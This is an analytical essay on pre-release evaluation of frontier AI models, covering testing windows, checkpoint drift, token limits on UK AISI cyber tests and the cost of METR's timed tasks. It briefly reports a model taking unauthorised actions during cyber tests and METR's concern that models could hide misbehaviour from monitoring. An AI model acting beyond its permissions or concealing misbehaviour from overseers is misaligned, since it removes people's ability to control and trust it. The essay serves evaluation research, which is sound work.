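Some unfinished work probably made no difference. During its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Infrastructure problems kept METR from running the alternatives on exactly the same tasks as its usual scaffold, and the assessment ended before it could complete a proper comparison. The partial results suggested that the alternatives were worse. OpenAI also assured METR that it had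 shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, although METR did not verify this.

Developers also run short of time. Anthropic skipped 3 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark when it tested Opus 4.6, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints". The model solved nearly all of the other 37 on every attempt, so the missing three could hardly have changed the conclusion. The disclosure is still useful because it lets readers judge that for themselves.

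### Testing a model before it is finished

A developer can give outside testers more days without delaying the launch if it shares an earlier checkpoint, but that checkpoint may differ from the model the public receives.

The UK institute (AISI) measured such a difference between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, one it tested before deployment and a newer one it received later. It ran both on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

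The earlier checkpoint had therefore never completed Cooling Tower. AISI describes the newer results on The Last Ones as stronger but does not repeat the older score. A reader of the first evaluation could have concluded that Mythos Preview was unable to finish the harder range. That was true of the checkpoint AISI had tested, but a later version with the same name could finish it.

Ten attempts is a small sample. Suppose AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts at Cooling Tower, all of which failed, and suppose the two checkpoints were in fact equally capable. There would then be three successes among twenty runs, and the chance that all three would fall in the second set of ten is

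(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105.

Luck alone would produce such a split about one time in ten, so the Cooling Tower result by itself is weak evidence of improvement. The case for improvement is stronger because AISI found better cyber results overall and concluded that later versions of a model can "meaningfully change" its estimates.

Later checkpoints are not better at everything. During the development of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that some versions did better on chemical and biological tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so it counted the best score that any version achieved. This cautious rule protects against an unlucky choice of checkpoint, but it only covers versions that someone tested, and an outside tester with a single early checkpoint has no later scores to include.

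Several weeks can still pass between a test and a release. METR (2026) worked with an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the summary came out on 9 November. Even that version seemed to METR to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If the model improved further in those 47 days, METR's observations understate the capabilities of the model Anthropic released. METR told readers about the gap and directed them to its more recent assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

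When testers have only had an early version of a model, a short check of the final version can fix much of the problem. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. A short check takes less time than repeating every test, but the testers need to choose the tasks most likely to reveal a change. Cooling Tower would have been a good choice for Mythos Preview, because a single success would have overturned the earlier conclusion.

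### The Financial Times account

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had shortened its testing. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, but testers had only days for the new o3 model. People involved in the work said that it had become less thorough and lacked resources. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

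OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The documented testing periods support part of the newspaper's story. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, which fits the six-month figure. METR had o1-preview for six days in 2024 and GPT-4.5 for seven in early 2025, so some testing periods were only days long by then. But METR had o3 for 15 days or three weeks. Either "days" refers to other testers, or the newspaper's sources were counting something narrower than METR was.

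The comparison between GPT-4 and o3 also mixes different kinds of work. The experts OpenAI recruited for GPT-4 probed the model by hand, while METR runs prepared software tasks. OpenAI's reply is partly persuasive here, because a company that automates its tests can do more of them in a week than it once did in a month. Automation helps much less with a new experiment or a laboratory trial, and it would not have produced Apollo's missing assessment of Opus 4.6.

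Anonymous testimony can show that people close to the work were worried and what they believed the reason was. It is weaker evidence of how long the testing took, because a tester may know the length of only one testing period and outsiders cannot tell whether the people who spoke were typical. It is weaker still as evidence of motive, since few testers are present when executives set a launch date. If the sources were right about the reason, it was commercial pressure rather than administrative convenience.

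Testimony is most useful when it leads to a claim that others can check. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning a model on specially collected data, only on older, less capable models. The Decoder checked this against OpenAI's published report on o3-mini, which included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. That leaves a dispute about whether the tests were good enough, which readers can judge without knowing who the sources were.

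One source, a former technical employee, called it bad practice to test an intermediate checkpoint and release a later one. OpenAI answered that the two were nearly identical. That may have been true of o3, but the later results for Mythos Preview show why a company needs to demonstrate it for each model.

In September 2026, a second Financial Times story cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 at all before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release.

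Anonymous sources are more reliable on whether the institute received the model than on whether testing has become less thorough, because people at the institute would know if they had received it. The UK Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, which does not contradict the report.

It is unclear why AISI was excluded. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected US organisations, but Ticong points out that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. One possible explanation is the Trump administration's reported request that developers keep new models from the British institute. Another is friction over AISI's earlier finding that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests, though there is no direct evidence for this second explanation. The exclusion doesn't seem to have lasted. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026),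 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the November system card for the next version, lists a section on testing by AISI in its contents.

METR, an outside tester, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. It was testing for automated AI research, so its work could not replace AISI's tests of hacking ability.

### Twenty business days

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out commitments for the companies that sign it. In the passage that miclchen quotes, the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for testing, for most of the risks it covers and most ways of testing a model. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year, similarly describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

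Among the documented cases, METR's access to GPT-5 came closest to the recommended 20 business days, or four working weeks. METR received the model exactly 20 business days before its release and delivered its preliminary results on the seventeenth of those days. Every other window in the table is shorter. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended time.

Those shorter windows don't by themselves show that a company broke a promise. Several came before the Code, and the words "most" and "often" allow exceptions. A developer could argue that Opus 4.6 was a modest update to Opus 4.5, not a substantially new system. That argument would be easier to accept if an outside tester, rather than the developer, had decided how much was new.

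Reporting deadlines don't set how long a test must last, so a company can meet the quarterly deadline in California's SB-53 with a test that took four weeks or three days.

Charnock and colleagues offer the most developed case for longer access. They argue that in three weeks or less, testers can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build tools for the particular model or repeat failed runs. With more time, testers can do these things and are less likely to miss a capability. They are also less likely to exaggerate one, because they can rerun a surprising result before reporting it.

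Extra days may help more than they seem to, because testers spend part of every window on preparation. If they need three business days to get access working and fix technical faults, a five-day window leaves two days for testing and a ten-day window leaves seven, which is three and a half times as many. A twenty-day window leaves seventeen, about two and a half times as many as the ten-day window. The three days are only an illustration, but they show why testers with very short windows tend to use tests they already have.

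Longer access also has drawbacks. The developer's staff have to supervise the testers for longer, and the release may slip. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model can change so much during 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. They also acknowledge that a short window is "convenient for developers to meet model release deadlines".

They base their argument on how testing works and on reports from evaluators. They don't measure how many additional dangerous capabilities a four-week test finds compared with a one-week test. They also assume that, with the same number of staff, more days always mean more hours of expert work. But an evaluator with a fixed team and several launches to test in the same month might have to spread the same hours over more days.

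The time testers need also depends on the kind of access they have. Most outside testers can only send prompts to a model and read its output. Charnock and colleagues propose letting some of them examine the model's internal workings or fine-tune it, which can reveal abilities that prompting misses. They suggest that this deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, since testers need fewer runs to get a precise result. But they also warn that testers usually need more time to use it, and that extra documents from the company are of little use if testers don't have time to read them. They recommend three levels of access, with the deepest for models that are a large step forward or whose release depends on the test results.

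Some questions can't be answered by testing a finished model before its release, even with another four weeks. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the developer's monitoring. It considered this impossible to check in a traditional test before deployment, because the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

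METR has also assessed Anthropic as a whole, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the work was not tied to the launch date of a single model. METR saw far more internal evidence than it gets when it tests one model, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take more of the assessment on trust.

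### Could the minimum become the habit?

A fixed minimum of 20 business days would improve on most documented testing windows, and it is easy to write into a contract and to check. Testers with a legal or contractual right to those four weeks would also not have to bargain for time when the developer had already announced a launch date.

But 20 business days could also become the new default because it is convenient. A developer that would have allowed six weeks for a difficult model might schedule exactly four, and testers might stop proposing experiments that take longer. The novice laboratory trials used in biology already take months, so a test plan built around 20 business days would leave them out. For a routine comparison with last year's model, though, four weeks could be longer than necessary.

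METR had exactly ten business days to test each of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both under an unpaid agreement covering AI research capabilities. METR doesn't explain the length in either case, but the match suggests that nobody set it separately for each model. Ten days may be what METR asked for, or it may be a standard term that suits both sides.

A developer could also meet the 20-day minimum without delaying its launch by handing over an earlier checkpoint, but the results would then apply to a less finished model. The minimum therefore needs a second rule about versions, such as a short retest of the final model and a delay if the scores have changed much.

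The more direct approach is for the tester to list the experiments that the risk calls for and estimate how long each would take. The developer would then set a window long enough for them or explain which ones it was leaving out. Testers could ask for too much, so the developer would still need some power to refuse. If it did refuse, the public record would at least show which experiments were left out and why, as it partly does for Apollo and Opus 4.6. A fixed number of days lets a developer comply fully without disclosing what its testers would have done with more time.

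## The UK AI Security Institute's token limit

A tester with plenty of time can still end each run too early. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete on their own, and it stops every run in those tests at 2.5 million tokens. The institute chose this limit itself and explained why. It later raised the limit twentyfold and measured the difference this made.

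### Why the runs stop at 2.5 million tokens

The limit applies to the institute's narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate an 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

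The institute uses these horizons to estimate how fast hacking ability is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

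AISI gives two reasons for the limit. Giving every model the same budget keeps results comparable over time, and without a limit, the newest models solve so many exercises that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. The horizon is the exercise length at which a model starts failing more than one time in five, so testers need exercises that the model fails. Only six exercises in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit.

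The institute says in the same post that the limit "understates what frontier models can do", so it disclosed both its motive and the direction of the error. The first reason is partly scientific. The second is closer to administrative convenience, because the institute was running out of hard exercises and a tight token limit made the existing ones hard again. Changing a setting is far less work than designing a twelve-hour exercise and paying experts to attempt it. The institute is also developing tougher tests, which would address the shortage directly.

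The limit probably did little harm when models were weaker. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the AI security company Irregular, reports that many earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. That began to change with the models of November 2025.

### How a token limit shortens the horizon

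A model attacking a system issues a command, reads the result and decides what to try next. Each round uses tokens, so a longer job should need more of them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* checked this on 78 of the institute's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, the institute took the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all models and compared its token count with the time a skilled human would need. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens, though with considerable scatter. Because the comparison used only the successful runs with the fewest tokens, inefficient models are unlikely to fully explain the trend.

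Suppose a model can solve any task that takes a human up to ten hours, and that it needs a million tokens for each of those hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it finishes only the tasks that take a human up to two and a half hours. The tester therefore reports a horizon of two and a half hours, although the model's real horizon is ten.

Statisticians call a run that hits the limit a censored observation. In the textbook example, a study of light bulbs ends after 1,000 hours, and the researchers know only that any bulb still burning lasts longer than that. Similarly, when a run stops at 2.5 million tokens, the tester knows only that the model had not succeeded by then. It might have succeeded at three million tokens or never, so a score that counts both cases as failures depends on the tester's budget as well as the model's ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest exercises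 on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

The effect is larger on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which Folkerts and colleagues introduced in an earlier paper. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as stealing data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit on the narrow suite.

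The institute allows up to 100 million tokens per run on this test, rather than its lower limit of 2.5 million. At the lower limit, it would have correctly recorded that no model could complete the attack, but that result would have been dangerously misleading about an attacker who could pay for more tokens. Even a completed run is weaker evidence than a real break-in would be, because the simulated network is small and undefended and the model starts with access to it.

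### One long run or many short ones

Testers can use a larger token budget serially, by letting a single run continue, which gives the model time to explore and fix its mistakes. They can also use it in parallel, by starting several separate runs and counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

Parallel runs help when a model sometimes makes a bad start but could finish within the limit, not when every run stops before the task can be finished. Forty runs of 2.5 million tokens add up to 100 million, more than three times the smallest budget at which any model completed The Last Ones, but each run would end long before the last step.

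McFadyen and colleagues compared the two methods on five public benchmarks by giving models either one run with the whole budget or ten runs with a tenth of it each. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the share of cases with a good enough answer rose from 50% with one run to 78% with ten. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks models to fix problems in real software, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, and one long run did better than ten short ones until the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

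Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several short runs. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester who keeps a tight limit on each run and compensates with more attempts will therefore miss more of what models can do as they improve.

The parallel scores also rest on the assumption that someone can pick out the correct answer from ten. That is a safe assumption in hacking, because an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but a patient given ten pieces of medical advice may not know which to follow.

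### What larger budgets revealed

In the March study, the institute and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in the model's exchange with its tools. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so that the model could continue after reaching the limit on how much text it can take in at once.

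AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already four times the limit used for the horizon estimates, would have recorded that no model could do those tasks.

Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. The institute illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per run, but doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million. The study had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the effect of better models from that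 of the software around them.

The later AISI study reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon of the best models it tested from roughly two hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

For the best models, then, 20 times the budget gave seven times the horizon. If the horizon grows as the budget raised to some power *a*, then

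*a* = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65.

By this rule, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by about 57%. In the made-up example, where tokens were the only obstacle below ten hours, doubling a small budget would double the horizon. The real models gained less, presumably because some tasks were too hard for them at any budget in this range.

A sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the institute's doubling time of 4.7 months. The best models therefore looked roughly a year less advanced under the low limit than under the higher one.

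This conversion is only illustrative, because the doubling time depends on the budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time is 4.7 months at the low budget, it is 2.9 months at the high one, and the gap shrinks to about eight months. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because it is longer than the longest exercise in the suite and so comes from extending a fitted curve past the available data.

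The steeper trend weakens the case for using the limit to compare models. Giving every model the same token budget keeps the test conditions equal, but newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit shortens their measured horizons more and understates the growth rate. The growth rate would be right only if the limit cut every model's horizon by the same factor. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 5.9-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 2.9 months grows about 17-fold, so the ratio between them nearly triples over the year. On these figures, a limit that cuts today's best horizon to a seventh would have cut the best horizon of a year earlier only to about two-fifths.

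Newer models' greater efficiency has the opposite effect. It lets them solve more tasks within a fixed limit, which makes progress at the low budget look faster. McFadyen and colleagues' estimates imply that, on the 27 cyber tasks every model in their comparison could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. Since the institute still found the steeper trend at the high budget, the extra successes in long runs seem to have mattered more.

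### Where extra tokens made little difference

The institute's cyber results don't hold in every subject. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI ten times each on every task in five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared scores at their own large budgets with scores at the upper end of what published evaluations normally allow.

| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
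|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because the usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a much bigger gain for software, about 25%, because it measures the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so each is worth about eight percentage points.

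HealthBench is the clearest counterexample. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the researchers let the models use more than 600 times as many. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and a model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback.

Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told models whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. Part of the larger gain may come from repeated guessing, which would not help someone who has no answer key. Hacking naturally provides this feedback, so a high score on a hacking test is a better guide to what an attacker could do.

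In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weak evidence against budgets of many millions of tokens, because the setting changed how much a model thought, not how long it could keep working. For Anthropic's models, the high setting meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The individual scores also need some caution, since *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found three errors in the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's maintainers then reproduced them.

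Time limits can distort scores much as token limits do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits the leaderboard work with finding that when time-outs interrupt runs, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy. For example, if each task in a set took a model 62 minutes, the model would score zero under a one-hour limit. A rival that worked 5% faster would finish each task in 59 minutes and solve them all. Their scores would suggest a huge difference in ability, even though the models differed only slightly in speed.

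Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the model. Companies that provide models limit how many requests a customer can send. Kapoor and colleagues warn that if an agent hits this limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the benchmark records a wrong answer. Testers can find such cases only by reading the logs, and they are most tempted to skip that work when a report is due.

### Who could afford a longer run

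One defence of token limits is that attackers have to pay for tokens too, so a test with no limit would exaggerate the danger. The March study reports that, at the 50-million-token limit, AISI spent about $10 on an average run and less than $60 on the most expensive. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, 2.5 million tokens would have cost at most about $3. Most of Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to $20, though a few hard ones approached $100. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 per run.

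A cost of $80 would hardly deter a criminal who wants to steal a company's data, particularly if the alternative is 20 hours of an expert's time. Under the Frontier Model Forum's standard, testers should match the effort of a realistic attacker, so they can set some limit, but not one as low as 2.5 million tokens. Results at small budgets are still useful for estimating how much harm someone with very little money could do.

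Irregular proposes choosing the budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is so small that almost nothing succeeds, and also when it is so large that testers keep paying for runs that went wrong long ago. AISI suggests looking for the budget in between where the cost per success is lowest.

Setting the token limit by cost per success is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can make the limit too low to find the most a model can do. In the institute's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every failed run uses its whole budget, each success takes about 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and at least 117 million at the larger. The smaller limit therefore has the lower cost per success, but it misses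 five-sixths of the successes found at the larger one. An attacker with one valuable target might gladly pay three times as much per success for the better odds.

The evaluator's costs are a weak defence of the limit in this case. The full suite in McFadyen and colleagues' data has 71 tasks with five runs each, so at $10 a run, testing a model would cost about $3,550. A government institute can afford that, though staff time and computer systems that can support long runs would add to the bill. A university group may be short of money. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of their evaluations only once because repeats were too expensive.

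Comparability is a better reason for keeping a figure at 2.5 million tokens, but testers can get that figure without stopping the runs there. McFadyen and colleagues let each run continue and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. If *κ* is that number, the score at any budget *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (runs with *κ* ≤ *t*) / (all runs).

One set of long runs therefore gives the score at 2.5 million tokens and at every larger budget up to the limit. This assumes that a model works the same way whether or not its budget is tight, which may not hold if it has access to its remaining token count. The same method can also provide a score low enough to yield a horizon, which is the institute's second need, so neither of the institute's reasons requires ending the run early.

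Whether a score obtained under a token limit is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight limit undermines a benchmark meant to measure an agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. If the benchmark is meant to measure only a particular model with particular software and a set budget, the score can be accurate but may not apply to other settings. The institute's full statement of a time horizon includes the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A minister or journalist who repeats only the number of hours is making the broader claim about general capacity.

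### Reporting a curve instead of one score

AISI now tests the most advanced models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It wants evaluators to publish a capability curve, which plots success against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

The institute is also trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether more computing still brings harder tasks within a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test of whether a curve has levelled off. They compare the score at the limit *L* with the score at half the limit:

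*g* = [*S*(*L*) − *S*(*L*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The result, *g*, is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if the curve kept its current slope. Anything below one point counts as weak growth. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million has a *g* of 6.6, so it's still improving. All ten models examined on the institute's narrow cyber tasks were above one point at 50 million tokens, so by this test even the larger budget is too small.

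A curve can flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps on average. A time-out or poor software can also flatten a curve by stopping the model from progressing further.

McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that describe how someone ran one of the seven benchmarks in their paper, and 42 gave no token limit, which would have taken one line to state. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a low token limit.

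Long runs will become expensive as tasks grow. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's larger budget, on work that would take a human engineer weeks. AISI is therefore developing ways to use cheaper runs to forecast how models would perform with high token budgets.

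Because the gain per doubling is steady, forecasters can start by extending the trend from small token budgets to larger ones. This works better for the average of a large suite than for a single task. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so extending the completion rate from those budgets would predict zero at any budget. Forecasters could instead extend the number of the task's 32 steps that a model completed. Evaluators would still need to check the forecasts against some full-length runs for each new generation, because newer models have gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

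## The length of METR's tasks

A bigger token budget helps only if the test contains tasks long enough to use it. In early 2026, METR's set of software tasks, the basis of the best-known estimates of how long a job an AI model can handle, no longer had enough of them. Writing long tasks and timing people on them is slow and expensive, and METR has been open about how this shaped its tests.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

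*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66 each take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. The HCAST collection supplied 97 tasks in programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from a minute to 30 hours. The RE-Bench collection supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.

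METR times skilled people as they attempt a task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long instead of five. METR then runs each model on each task several times (eight in the original paper, six now) and marks each run as a success or a failure.

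Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match each model's results. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer.

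On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that gap, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on two-hour tasks 80% of the time.

The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

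Kwa and colleagues' main finding was that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What it costs to time an expert

METR collected more than 800 timed attempts for the paper, totalling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues don't report what these cost, but in another calculation they value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour. At that rate, the hours would be worth about $363,000. Someone also had to write each task, build a program to score it and find people qualified to attempt it. In an online discussion, one researcher estimated that the HCAST and RE-Bench timings took several researcher-years of work.

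Many of the paid hours produced no usable completion time. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, so METR needed almost two attempts for each success. Longer tasks often took more attempts per success.

METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. On RE-Bench, it gave them a fixed eight-hour session and asked for the best possible score. The standard a model had to reach was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. So eight hours is the length of the session, not a measurement of how long the problem takes. It is also an ordinary working day, which is easy to put in a contract, but Kwa and colleagues don't say why METR chose it, so convenience is only an inference.

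METR had no timed success on 21 HCAST tasks, about 12% of the original suite, so it estimated their length from its own trial runs and similar tasks. In the enlarged 2026 suite, 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR could not get valid timings, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Most of the longer tasks have no timed baseline, as one of the time-horizon paper's main authors acknowledged in a note published by METR (2026). The human times are therefore least reliable for the longer tasks, which matter most in testing the newest models.

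METR's estimates of task length can be too short or too long. METR discards failed attempts, so a person who gives up after seven hours has no effect on a task's rating. That makes hard tasks look shorter than they are and understates the horizon of a model that solves them. But METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, which makes the horizons too long when measured against an experienced employee's time. In a small comparison on METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One five-minute repair took a contractor 81 minutes.

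Cost also affected what kind of tasks METR chose. Very few of them can be ruined by a single mistake, and Kwa and colleagues say this was partly to reduce the expected cost of human baselines. If one slip can ruin a task, METR may pay someone for a day's work and get no completion time from it. Mistakes in real work are often harder to recover from, since a hacker who trips an alarm, for example, may not get a second try.

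Automatic scoring also makes it practical to test a model on hundreds of tasks, but it favours work with a clear right answer. METR rated its longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and they averaged 3.2 out of 16. Writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15. METR later found that models did substantially worse when their output was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. These shortcuts probably make models look more capable than they would be on real projects, which errs on the side of caution in a safety test.

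According to the METR note, the team did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result" because building tasks and timing people were both "super expensive".

The shortcut was reasonable for measuring how fast horizons were growing, which was the paper's purpose. Kwa and colleagues calculated when models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. That date would be about seven months later if every model's horizon were really half as long as measured, and almost five years later if the doubling time were twice as long. Rough task lengths hardly matter to such a forecast, but a decision about releasing a particular model depends on what that model can do, and the note's author didn't count any single model's exact horizon among the important results.

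### Did budgets set the length?

METR relies on donations. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million for METR's work. A year later, METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, for projects that include studying what models can do on their own and tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development.

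There is no direct evidence that funding cycles shaped the suites, and the documented constraint is the cost of each task. Neither these announcements nor the time-horizon paper connects the length of METR's tasks to a grant period or a budget year, and the UK institute did not cite a budget cycle in its published reasons for its token limit.

As a rough calculation, suppose METR wanted 50 month-long tasks, with four people attempting each one. That would take 33,400 hours of work and cost about $4.8 million at $143.61 an hour. If half the attempts failed and METR insisted on four successes per task, the cost would double. A shortage of money was a real obstacle when METR designed the suite, because even the $4.8 million version would have used nearly all the money it wanted for one of its lines of work in 2026, although that is less than 7% of the $71 million.

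A lack of money therefore explains the short tasks less well now than it did in 2025, but other obstacles remain despite the new donations. Few qualified people can set aside a month for a test. Work of that length usually involves colleagues and changing goals, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained exercise that can be scored automatically. Nguyen and Fithian also think it would be difficult to add tasks longer than the suite's current maximum of 30 hours.

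### A larger suite reaches its limit

METR revised the suite in January 2026. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The estimates rose from the old suite to the new one, though not by much compared with their uncertainty. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went from two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, to just under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 went from four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval of under two hours to more than 20, to about five hours and 20 minutes. Both new figures fall inside the old intervals, so they are consistent with the earlier measurements. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

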